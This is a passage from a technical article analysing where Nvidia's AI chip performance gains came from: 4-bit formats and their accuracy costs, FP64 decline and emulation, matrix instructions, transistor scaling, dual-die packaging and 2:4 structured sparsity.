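The average error is 0.074 in NVFP4 and 0.113 in MXFP4. NVFP4 keeps the largest number exactly, but it turns 0.90 into 0.75 and rounds 0.08 to zero. In FP8 without scaling, 0.90 would become 0.875, an error of less than 3 percent. In either 4-bit format, a single outlier makes the smaller numbers in its block much less accurate, because the scale factor has to accommodate the outlier and pushes them toward zero. NVFP4's smaller blocks help because each outlier affects fewer numbers.

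Language models can tolerate such errors largely because each result inside the model is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

### Does 4-bit inference lose precision?

In his March 2026 keynote, Huang said Nvidia had demonstrated NVFP4 inference "without loss of precision", according to Nvidia's transcript (2026). Taken literally, this is false, because NVFP4 rounds numbers, and the rounding also changes what models write. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports an experiment that converted only a model's weights to NVFP4. The model's first choice for the next token changed at 8 to 13 percent of positions, but its average score on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, presumably because many of the changed tokens were near-ties or led to equally good answers.

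Huang more likely meant that the answers are as good as before, which is nearly true for large models. In *K2-Horizon*, NVFP4 lowered benchmark scores by 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The benchmarks used short inputs, so they do not show how well the models handle very long ones.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, includes tests on longer tasks in which a model works as an agent. One of the models solved 52.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified in both BF16 and NVFP4. In NVFP4, it scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model, so the gain gives an idea of how much of these differences is noise.

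Small models lose more accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 200 questions per test. In NVFP4, its score fell from 85.8 to 82.0 percent on grade-school math problems and from 57.7 to 56.4 percent on a test of general knowledge. The second drop is within the margin of error, so the knowledge test alone would not have shown a clear loss. The 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* lost 6.9 points in a different 4-bit format.

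Two months before Huang's keynote, Nvidia's *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) called the accuracy drop in small models "often non-negligible". It proposed distillation as a remedy, which means training the 4-bit model to imitate the original.

*K2-Horizon* traced the accuracy loss to the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. When these had 8 or 16 bits and only the weights had 4, the loss disappeared. But a Tensor Core reaches its 4-bit speed only when both of the numbers it multiplies have 4 bits. With 8- or 16-bit activations, users still save memory and memory traffic but give up the faster arithmetic in Nvidia's peak figures.

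Full NVFP4 seems to lower a large model's scores by about a point or less on most benchmarks, while the B200's peak speed in this format is twice its peak speed in FP8. Most customers would probably accept that trade, so it is reasonable to count the speedup as real progress in inference. It is less valuable for small models, at least without retraining.

### Training in 4 bits

Training is harder in 4 bits because the errors can build up over millions of steps. Researchers measure the damage mainly by the loss, which reflects how badly the model predicts text.

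In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher near the end. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the FP8 model. Its average math score was slightly higher, but its coding score was lower, at 56.7 against 59.5. Nvidia suspects the coding difference is noise.

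The run needed several techniques to work. One was stochastic rounding, which rounds a gradient of 2.4 to 2 with 60 percent probability and to 3 with 40 percent probability, so that the rounded values average 2.4. Another was a transformation that spreads each outlier over many numbers.

Nvidia also left about 16 percent of the linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in BF16. When it converted all of them to FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and the model got worse. These exceptions reduce the speedup. At peak, Nvidia's GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as BF16 arithmetic, and FP8 twice as fast. If 85 percent of the work runs four times as fast and 15 percent no faster, the whole job runs 2.8 times as fast as in BF16, but only about 1.4 times as fast as in FP8.

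Later experiments narrowed the gap in loss but did not remove the need for exceptions. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from earlier work and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can be misleading. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the excess loss of an 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.87 to 6.5 percent depending on the 4-bit method.

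*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the model at three points, trained them in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The gap averaged less than 0.4 percent. This test is less demanding than a full BF16 run because all three copies started from weights that 4-bit training had produced. The main run diverged at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, so the number format was probably not the cause.

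| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | about 1.5% at the end |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
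| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | BF16 from three copies | under 0.4% |

Making up for a one percent increase in loss can take much more training. In Nvidia's 2025 experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model ended with an excess loss of about 2.5 percent in MXFP4 and 1.5 percent in NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to close that gap of one percentage point. At the same rate, eliminating an excess of 1.5 percent would take nearly 60 percent more tokens, and eliminating an excess of 0.4 percent would take about 13 percent more. This extrapolates from a single comparison, but it suggests that early 4-bit methods could have lost much of their speedup, while the method used for the largest model kept most of it.

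However, a higher loss does not always mean a worse model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia switched a model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, which improved the loss but not the scores on practical tasks. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found something similar in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples. The gap in loss between the 4-bit and BF16 models kept widening, yet over three runs the 4-bit models scored about two points higher on one year's problems from AIME, a math competition, and about one point lower on the next year's.

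The evidence for 4-bit training is good but comes mostly from Nvidia, which sells the chips. It is also evidence for mixed-precision training, which keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision.

### A step that chips can take only once

Only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and each would cut memory use by less than half because the scale factors do not shrink. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would need 2.5 bits per number and a 1-bit format 1.5, so memory use would fall by a factor of 1.8 and then 1.7.

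Accuracy is the greater obstacle. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and training already diverges when every layer uses 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider continued gains from shorter numbers implausible, and argue that Huang's law overstates progress by mixing formats. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list no format shorter than 4 bits. Better formats of the same length may still help, mainly by improving accuracy. In Dally's 4-bit comparison, a logarithmic format had a maximum error of 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating point.

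A forecast based on Dally's chart should therefore not assume another 32-fold gain from number formats over the next twelve years. Even if 1-bit models worked as well as today's, they would add only another factor of 4 under the proportional rule.

### The decline of 64-bit arithmetic

Scientists who simulate the weather, the flow of air over a wing or the inside of a reactor mostly use FP64, which is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. These simulations calculate each state from the one before, so a small rounding error can grow over many steps. FP4 is accurate to less than one digit, so its speed helps these scientists only if they can combine many low-precision operations into one high-precision operation.

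The table shows the peak speeds of recent Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity. The FP64 column leaves out emulation, and for the H100 it also leaves out the Tensor Cores, which roughly double its FP64 speed for matrix multiplication.

| Chip | Year | FP64 | INT8 | Shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 2,000 | 2,000 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2024 | 40 | 4,500 | 10,000 (FP4) |
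| B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 330 | 14,000 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 250 | 35,000 (FP4) |

The B300 has the same architecture as the B200 but about 97 percent less FP64 speed, because Nvidia used the silicon for 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin restores most of that speed, and Nvidia (2026) advertises its "native double-precision (FP64) performance" to scientific customers, including Los Alamos National Laboratory. TechBriefly (2026) pointed out that Rubin is still one trillion operations per second slower in FP64 than the four-year-old H100. Over the same period, the speed of the shortest format has risen more than 17-fold. INT8 speed has fallen even further than FP64 speed, so Dally's chart would show Rubin at an eighth of the H100's speed if it really tracked INT8.

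Nvidia responds with emulation, which builds FP64 results out of shorter numbers. A common method, the Ozaki-II scheme, turns the entries of two matrices into large whole numbers, divides each by up to 16 small numbers such as 255 and 253, and keeps the remainders, which fit into 8 bits. The chip multiplies each pair of remainder matrices with its fast 8-bit circuits, then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to reconstruct the full product. Nvidia says Rubin can perform 200 trillion FP64 operations per second in matrix multiplication with emulation.

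Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues tested the method in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026). They work for AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, which is promoting its own chip with strong FP64 performance. On a B200, emulation with 16 remainders multiplied large matrices about 3.5 times as fast as the FP64 circuits, but took more than three times as long on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. It used up to three times the normal amount of memory. The results agreed closely with ordinary FP64 except when the numbers within a matrix varied enormously in size.

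On the B300, emulating FP64 with FP8 was up to 80 times as fast as using the chip's FP64 circuits, mainly because those circuits are so slow. Emulation reached 88 trillion operations per second, about 2.4 times the B200's speed without emulation.

A greater limitation is that the method works only for matrix multiplication. In the AMD team's tests, matrix multiplication made up most of the work in only one of eleven scientific programs and benchmarks. Defenders of the new chips reply that memory speed already limits most scientific programs, so slower arithmetic would not hurt their performance. The AMD team confirmed that memory limits most programs on its current chip. But Rubin combines faster memory with less FP64 arithmetic, so the team estimated that arithmetic would limit about 50 of the 131 pieces of code it had measured if they ran on Rubin. The estimate was about 100 for AMD's own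 AI chip, the MI455X, which can perform only 5 trillion FP64 operations per second.

Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) takes the opposite view, that FP8 emulation can replace FP64 hardware across scientific computing. Independent testing is under way. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2-fold for matrix multiplication on Blackwell but warns of hidden penalties that depend on the data. Even if emulation proves reliable, scientists would get only a small part of the speedup that AI users have had from shorter numbers, because replacing one FP64 multiplication takes a dozen or more 8-bit multiplications.

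## Matrix instructions and the transistors behind them

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply, but on the GPUs of 2012 multiplication accounted for only a small part of the energy used in AI calculations. Most went into handling instructions. Dally credits the instructions that reduced this waste with a factor of 12.5, the second largest in his list. He credits better manufacturing with only 2.5, which looks low for a decade in which the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips rose elevenfold.

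### The cost of an instruction

A typical instruction tells the chip to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The chip must first fetch the instruction from memory, decode it to determine which circuits to use, and fetch the three numbers. According to Dally's Hot Chips slides, these steps together use 30 picojoules in a 45-nanometer manufacturing process. That is 20 times the energy of the multiply-add, which uses 1.5 picojoules in FP16.

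Ordinary processors waste far more energy, partly because they guess which instructions will come next and discard the work when they guess wrong. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) gives the example of an Arm A15 processor, which uses 250 picojoules for an instruction that adds two 16-bit integers. The addition itself uses 0.032 picojoules, about one part in 8,000.

### From one multiplication to 64

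Engineers can reduce the waste by making each instruction do more arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia's Pascal generation, which includes the P100, added an instruction for a four-element dot product:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + *a*₄*b*₄.

It also adds the result to a running total, so it does four multiplications and four additions for the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

The V100 of 2017 went much further with its Tensor Cores. One instruction, which Nvidia's engineers call HMMA, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the product to a third. Each of the 16 entries in the product is a four-element dot product, so the instruction does 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dally said in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture at the National University of Singapore, that the name "tensor cores" came from Nvidia's marketing department, which disliked the engineers' abbreviation.

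Matrix multiplication suits this approach because it uses each number several times. A single multiply-add needs three numbers, so 64 separate ones need 192. The 4 × 4 matrix instruction does the same 64 multiply-adds with only 48 numbers, the entries of three matrices. In general, an *n* × *n* instruction does *n*³ multiply-adds with 3*n*² numbers, or 3/*n* numbers per multiply-add. Larger matrices are therefore more efficient, and later Tensor Cores accept them.

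The table uses Dally's energy figures for FP16. The last column is the sum of arithmetic and overhead, divided by the number of multiply-adds.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiply-add | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

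Dally's slides list the overhead as 2,000 percent for the first instruction, 500 percent for the second and 22 percent for the third, the matrix instruction. The first two percentages are relative to the arithmetic, but the third is correct only as a share of the total. Relative to the arithmetic, the matrix instruction's overhead is 27 percent.

A fourth instruction, introduced in 2018, multiplies matrices of 8-bit integers and uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic. Dally does not state in his slides how many multiply-adds it does, but by his figures an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition together use 0.3 picojoules, so 160 picojoules would be enough for about 500 multiply-adds.

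The effect is visible in the specifications that *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists for two 300-watt chips, the P100 and the V100. The V100 was 1.4 times as fast as the P100 in FP32, which ran on its ordinary circuits, and 5.9 times as fast in FP16, where it could use its Tensor Cores.

### The factor of 12.5

Dally's slides do not explain where 12.5 comes from. It is plausible, since the energy for each multiply-add in the table falls from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules, a 14-fold improvement. But the other three factors multiply to 80, and 12.5 is exactly the number needed to bring the product to 1,000, so Dally may have calculated it by dividing 1,000 by 80.

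The gains from complex instructions and number formats are also harder to separate than the two factors suggest. On a chip that does one multiply-add per instruction, shorter numbers save little energy because the arithmetic uses so little of the total. In Dally's figures, an FP32 multiply-add uses 4.6 picojoules, or 34.6 with the overhead. Switching to FP16 reduces the total to 31.5, a gain of only 10 percent. Shorter numbers save a large share of the energy only when matrix instructions spread the overhead over many operations.

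The credit each change gets therefore depends on which one comes first. The next table shows the results for both orders, assuming that an instruction always has 30 picojoules of overhead, though fetching shorter numbers would use somewhat less.

| Order of changes | Gain credited to FP16 | Gain credited to matrix instructions | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 first | 1.1 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| Matrix instructions first | 2.3 | 6.8 | 15.8 |

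The total is the same in both rows, but the factor credited to matrix instructions falls by more than half. Dally's list is a reasonable guide to which changes mattered, but the size of each factor depends partly on how the gains are divided among them.

Nvidia can't repeat this gain. In the Singapore lecture, Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 percent. Eliminating it would let Nvidia's chips do only about 12 percent more arithmetic with the same energy. In 2012, eliminating the overhead would have allowed 21 times as much.

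Future energy savings therefore have to come from the arithmetic and from moving data. In an experimental AI chip that Nvidia's researchers built, arithmetic accounts for 47 percent of the energy use, and moving and storing data for the other 53 percent, according to Dally's Hot Chips slides. Reading data from farther away takes much more energy. By his figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules, while reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes 50. Of those 50, 45 go into carrying signals to and from the right part of the memory.

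More complex instructions also make a chip less flexible. A chip that could run only one AI model would have almost no overhead, but would become useless when researchers changed the model. In *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026), the NUS School of Computing's account of the lecture, Dally says good instructions are complex enough to spread the overhead "but still general enough to support almost any application". Matrix multiplication meets this test within AI because nearly every model relies on it, but programs that do little of it gain little from Tensor Cores.

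### Why manufacturing gets only 2.5

Process names such as "28-nanometer" and "5-nanometer" are "a little bit made up", as Dally said in Singapore. If they were real measurements, Nvidia's move from one to the other would have shrunk every feature by a factor of 5.6, and 31 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Dally considers the spacing between neighboring metal wires the most important dimension, and he said it shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28- and 4-nanometer processes.

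The chips' transistor densities are consistent with that. The K20X has 12.9 million transistors per square millimeter, and the H100 has 98.3 million, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. This 7.6-fold increase is equivalent to shrinking each side of a transistor by a factor of 2.76.

Dally's factor is lower than 7.6 because it measures energy efficiency. He said in the lecture that he had used performance per watt to determine what manufacturing contributed. He was describing the later version of his list, where the factor is 3, but the same reasoning explains the earlier 2.5.

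Under Dennard scaling, the energy a transistor uses each time it switches would have fallen by a factor of 2.76³, or 21. Voltage now barely falls, so the energy falls only about as much as the capacitance. Dally noted in his 2022 slides that capacitance falls more slowly than the dimensions, so the gain should be somewhat less than 2.76. This fits his figure of 2.5.

If Nvidia had shrunk the K20X and filled the freed space with copies of it, the new chip would have had room for 7.6 copies. Within the old power limit, it could have run only 2.5 of them at the original clock speed. To use the other transistors, Nvidia had to raise the power limit or reduce the energy needed for each calculation. Matrix instructions and shorter numbers reduced that energy.

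### Where the extra transistors went

*Inside Kepler* (Nyland and Jones, 2012), Nvidia's presentation on the chip in the K20X, gives the chip's transistor count as 7.1 billion. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 80 billion. The table includes both counts and takes those for other chips from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, which lists 208 billion for the B200. The last column is each chip's speed on Dally's chart divided by its transistor count.

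| Chip | Process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | TOPS per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 28 nm | 7.1 | 551 | 13 | 0.55 |
| M40 | 28 nm | 8.0 | 601 | 13 | 0.86 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 23 |
| H100 | 5 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 | 50 |
| B200 | 4 nm | 208 | two dies | not listed | 96 |

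The thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 is therefore the product of 11.3 times as many transistors and 90 times as much speed from each. Over those ten years, the number of transistors doubled about every 2.9 years, which is slower than Moore's law. The doubling would have taken even longer if Nvidia had not made the die 1.5 times as large.

Dally's factor of 2.5 leaves out much of what the extra transistors contributed, because engineers can also use transistors to save energy, and those savings appear under other headings. Nvidia did this in 2012 with the Kepler generation, which includes the K20X. HPCwire (2012) reported that the full Kepler chip had 2,880 small processing cores, compared with 512 in the previous generation, and ran them at about half the clock speed. Nyland and Jones estimated that the slower design needed 1.8 times as much area for its logic circuits, but that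 those circuits used 10 percent less power and the clock circuits 50 percent less. An engineer could credit the efficiency gain to clever design or to the new process that made room for the cores.

The H100's matrix units raise the same question. In 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100. It has 132 processing blocks where the A100 has 108, each block's Tensor Cores do twice as much work per clock cycle, and the clock runs about 30 percent faster. Multiplied together, these give

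1.22 × 2 × 1.3 = 3.2.

The extra blocks and the larger Tensor Cores need transistors, and the clock speed depends on both the manufacturing process and the design. So none of the three gains came entirely from manufacturing or from architecture.

Other transistors went into memory. Shared cache, a fast memory that holds recently used data, grew from 1.5 megabytes on the K20X's chip to 50 megabytes on the H100. This 33-fold increase doesn't affect Dally's chart, because peak speed is calculated as if data always arrived on time. It does help real programs, because they read less from external memory.

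### Does Huang's law depend on Moore's law?

Hruska called the idea of a Huang's law separate from Moore's law an illusion because most of the jumps on Dally's chart coincided with a new manufacturing process. The only exceptions he saw were the M40 and the step from the V100's generation to the next. TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, was forecasting only limited performance gains from future processes. Hruska concluded that AI chips would also improve more slowly.

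The transistor densities weaken the first part of this argument. Hruska counted the V100 as a product of a new process, but its transistors are only 3 percent denser than those of the P100, and Dally's chart groups the two chips together. Yet the V100 brought the largest single jump in the chart. If it counts as a third exception, the steps without a real change of process produced a 21-fold gain, or 4.4 of the ten doublings, and the other steps produced a 47-fold gain, or 5.6 doublings. Some of those 5.6 came from changes that happened to arrive with a new process, such as FP16 in the P100 and sparsity in the A100.

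However, improvements that arrive without a new process may still depend on earlier process advances. One test is to estimate how fast an H100 would be if Nvidia had to build it with the 28-nanometer process of 2012. At the K20X's density, its 80 billion transistors would cover 6,200 square millimeters, more than seven times the area of the largest die in the table. A die of the H100's actual size would hold about an eighth of the design. At the H100's clock speed, it would reach about 520 TOPS.

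By this estimate, better manufacturing made the H100 7.6 times as fast, three times the contribution in Dally's list, and accounts for about 2.9 of the ten doublings rather than 1.3. The true figure may be higher, because a 28-nanometer chip would probably need a slower clock. But even without any progress in manufacturing, the hypothetical chip would be 133 times as fast as the K20X, which is equivalent to doubling every 17 months for ten years.

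This supports The Chip Letter's reply to Hruska that Huang's law depends on Moore's law "but only in part". Without better manufacturing processes, progress would have been slower but still dramatic. The finding also fits Dally's (2020) prediction in *Domain-Specific Accelerators* that future gains would come mainly from specialization, meaning circuits designed for a particular kind of work. He estimated that specialized circuits could be 10 to 10,000 times as fast or efficient as an ordinary processor.

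But that range is the gap between a general-purpose design and a specialized one, which a chip can close only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore call specialization a viable way to improve performance "at least temporarily". Nvidia's GPUs have already removed most of the instruction overhead and adopted very short numbers, so they have much less to gain from further specialization than they did in 2012.

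These sources contributed little in the step from the H100 to the B200. Each of the B200's two dies has 104 billion transistors, 1.3 times as many as the H100, and is 1.25 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Speed grew no faster than the number of transistors, as Hruska had predicted would happen once the easy gains ran out. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nvidia, which also used some of the silicon to support 4-bit arithmetic.

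Hruska was therefore wrong to deny that AI chips had their own source of progress, but he was probably right that they would come to depend more on manufacturing. Dally, by contrast, said in Singapore that Nvidia was gaining less from new processes and more from architecture over time. That was true of the decade to 2022. For it to remain true, Nvidia will need new ideas that save as much energy as matrix instructions did, and by Dally's own figure of 11 percent, those savings can't come from lower instruction overhead.

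### The largest possible die, and two of them

Making the die larger is another way to add transistors, but Nvidia's largest dies are already near the maximum size. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto one part of a silicon wafer at a time. A die can be no larger than the area exposed at once, known as the reticle limit. The area of Nvidia's largest dies rose from 551 square millimeters for the K20X to 815 for the V100 and has barely changed since.

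With the B200, Nvidia began joining two maximum-size dies in one package. AMD had done something similar earlier, and Wccftech noted that Nvidia's H100 still used a single die. Nvidia had sold boards with two GPU dies as early as the Kepler generation, including the K80, but those dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board. The connection between the B200's dies carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the 8 of its external memory, which makes it practical for software to treat the two dies as one GPU.

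Splitting a chip in two also reduces waste, because each flaw ruins less silicon. Two dies should therefore be cheaper to produce than one die twice the size, even if a machine could print one that large. But each of the B200's dies is already as large as possible, so splitting the chip doesn't make each die cheaper to produce than the H100's.

The B200's comparison with Moore's law also depends on whether both of its dies are counted. Counting both, the number of transistors rose 29-fold from the K20X in 12 years, doubling every 2.5 years. Counting one, it rose 14.6-fold, doubling every 3.1 years. The single die is the better comparison because Moore's law is about adding components at little added cost, and the second die adds 104 billion transistors mainly by using twice as much silicon.

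Dally acknowledged this in Singapore, saying that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU and that the 5,000-fold gain was "really 2,500". When an audience member doubted that AI computing could grow as much in the next ten years as in the last, Dally replied that Nvidia could manage it if performance kept doubling with every GPU generation. At two years per generation, performance per GPU would grow 32-fold in a decade, the same as under Moore's law.

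## Structured sparsity

Sparsity is the smallest factor in Dally's list, a twofold gain introduced with the A100 in 2020. Trained language models don't normally contain the pattern of zeros it needs, so engineers must create it by setting half of the weights to zero, which usually makes the model worse.

### How the hardware skips zeros

*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2021) describes the method, called 2:4 sparsity. Software first divides each row of a weight matrix into groups of four and prunes each group by setting at least two weights to zero, normally the two smallest. It then stores only the two remaining weights in each group, each with a 2-bit label for its position. When the chip multiplies the row by a column of inputs, the Tensor Core uses the labels to select the inputs that match the stored weights and ignores the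 others.

The table shows this for a row of eight weights.

| | Group 1 | | | | Group 2 | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| After pruning | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The chip stores 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.6 with the positions 0, 2, 1 and 3, and calculates

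0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.3.

Using all eight weights would have given 4.5. In an 8-bit format, the original row takes up 64 bits and the compressed row takes up 4 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 40 bits, so the labels reduce the memory saving from 50 percent to 38 percent.

Suppose the circuit does four multiplications per clock cycle. It then needs two cycles for the original row and one for the compressed row. The sparse peak figure counts the compressed row as eight multiplications, including the four that the chip skipped. The A100's 1,248 trillion operations per second on Dally's chart include such skipped work. The chip never does more than 624 trillion per second, which is known as its dense figure. Counting the skipped work is reasonable if the pruned model is as good as the original, because the customer then gets the same result in half the time.

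### How much of the doubling programs get

In 2021 Mishra and colleagues measured nearly twofold speedups on the A100, but only for very large matrices. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) tested three later Nvidia GPUs on the linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made these layers 1.65 times as fast on the L40S, 1.42 times on the H100 and 1.33 times on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip.

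Whole models gain less, because attention and some other parts of the calculation don't shrink. Qin also ran a sparse and a dense version of Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In FP8, the sparse model processed prompts 27 percent faster than the dense one, and generated answers 18 percent faster for a single user and 16 percent faster for 64 requests at once. In BF16, it processed prompts slightly more slowly and generated answers for a single user 15 percent more slowly. The BF16 slowdown is partly a software problem, since Nvidia's library for sparse matrices did much better on the same GPU.

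The speedup also depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) found in *SpenseGPT* that sparse multiplication on a B200 approached twice the speed of dense multiplication with very many tokens, but was sometimes slower with few.

### What pruning does to language models

Mishra and colleagues preserved accuracy by training each model normally, pruning it, and then repeating the whole training with the pruned weights held at zero. This worked for a wide range of networks of the time, such as image classifiers and the early language model BERT. Doubling the training compute is much harder to justify for today's largest models, so researchers have recently tried to prune with little or no retraining.

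Lee and colleagues pruned only the MLP layers of two models, the blocks between the attention layers, without retraining. They averaged each model's scores on four tests of math, science, coding and following instructions. SparseGPT, the best existing method, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. It lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 71.7 to 60.3 and Seed-OSS-36B's from 73.9 to 65.2. Wanda, a simpler method that doesn't adjust the remaining weights, lowered the averages to 19.0 and 9.9. *SlideSparse*, by Shao, Hao and colleagues, reports a separate test in which 2:4 pruning cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54 to 15 percent.

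Pruning fewer weights keeps scores closer to those of the original models. When Lee and colleagues carefully selected half of the MLP weights to leave dense, the two averages were 70.8 and 73.1, within about a point of the originals. These partly sparse models generated answers up to 1.2 times as fast as dense ones on B200 GPUs.

Retraining also helps, but it takes a lot of data. The next table shows Qin's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The math score is the share of 250 grade-school problems solved, with a margin of error of about six points.

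| Format | Pruning and retraining | Perplexity | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | none | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| FP8 | pruned only | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| FP8 | pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| FP8 | pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |
| NVFP4 | none | 6.98 | 46.0% |
| NVFP4 | pruned only | 108.83 | 2.0% |
| NVFP4 | pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 10.22 | 13.2% |

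The two retrained FP8 models have almost the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. The longer run also used different data, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a study that reports only perplexity can make a pruned model look much better than it is.

The NVFP4 results are worse partly because Blackwell's 4-bit circuits require a coarser pattern. They divide the weights into groups of eight, each made up of four adjacent pairs, and keep two whole pairs. This can remove a large weight because its neighbor is small and keep a small weight because its neighbor is large. A model already retrained for ordinary 2:4 sparsity loses a third of its remaining weights when converted to this pattern.

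Some published models lose less accuracy. PyTorch lists a LLaMA-3-8B model whose average score fell only from 70.7 to 66.8 with 2:4 sparsity and 4-bit weights. The weights to delete were chosen by a learned method, and a small set of weights was added to correct the errors. The average also covers four multiple-choice tests, which don't require the long chains of steps where pruned models do worst.

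### Sparsity or shorter numbers?

For most of the time since 2020, customers could double their peak speed by halving the number of bits instead of using sparsity. Qin compared the two options and found that sparse 16-bit weights caused about seven times as much error as dense FP8 and were slower on all three GPUs, by 26 percent on the H100.

Rounding keeps an approximate version of every weight, and each additional bit halves the error. Pruning deletes weights, and storing the remaining ones more precisely doesn't bring them back. For random numbers with a normal distribution, 2:4 pruning removes 13 percent of the sum of squares, which is a relative error of 36 percent (the square root of 0.13). Rounding the same numbers causes an error of 0.6 percent with 8-bit integers and 11.7 percent with 4-bit integers.

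Sparsity is therefore worth considering mainly when a chip doesn't support a shorter number format. That favors Nvidia in the long run, because formats can't get much shorter and sparsity can still add speed after they stop shrinking.

### Who uses it

Public evidence suggests that few people use structured sparsity. In December 2024 Red Hat (2024) announced custom software for running sparse FP8 models on the H100 in vLLM, calling it "a new chapter in inference optimization". In March 2026 vLLM's maintainers removed support for 2:4 sparsity, which Qin says few users relied on. The companion tool for compressing models, *LLM Compressor* (Red Hat AI and vLLM Project, 2024), also dropped it, and its documentation gives the reason as a "lack of hardware support and usage". The hardware explanation is surprising, because every generation of Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the A100 has supported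 sparsity, and Lee and colleagues note that chips from AMD and Meta do too.

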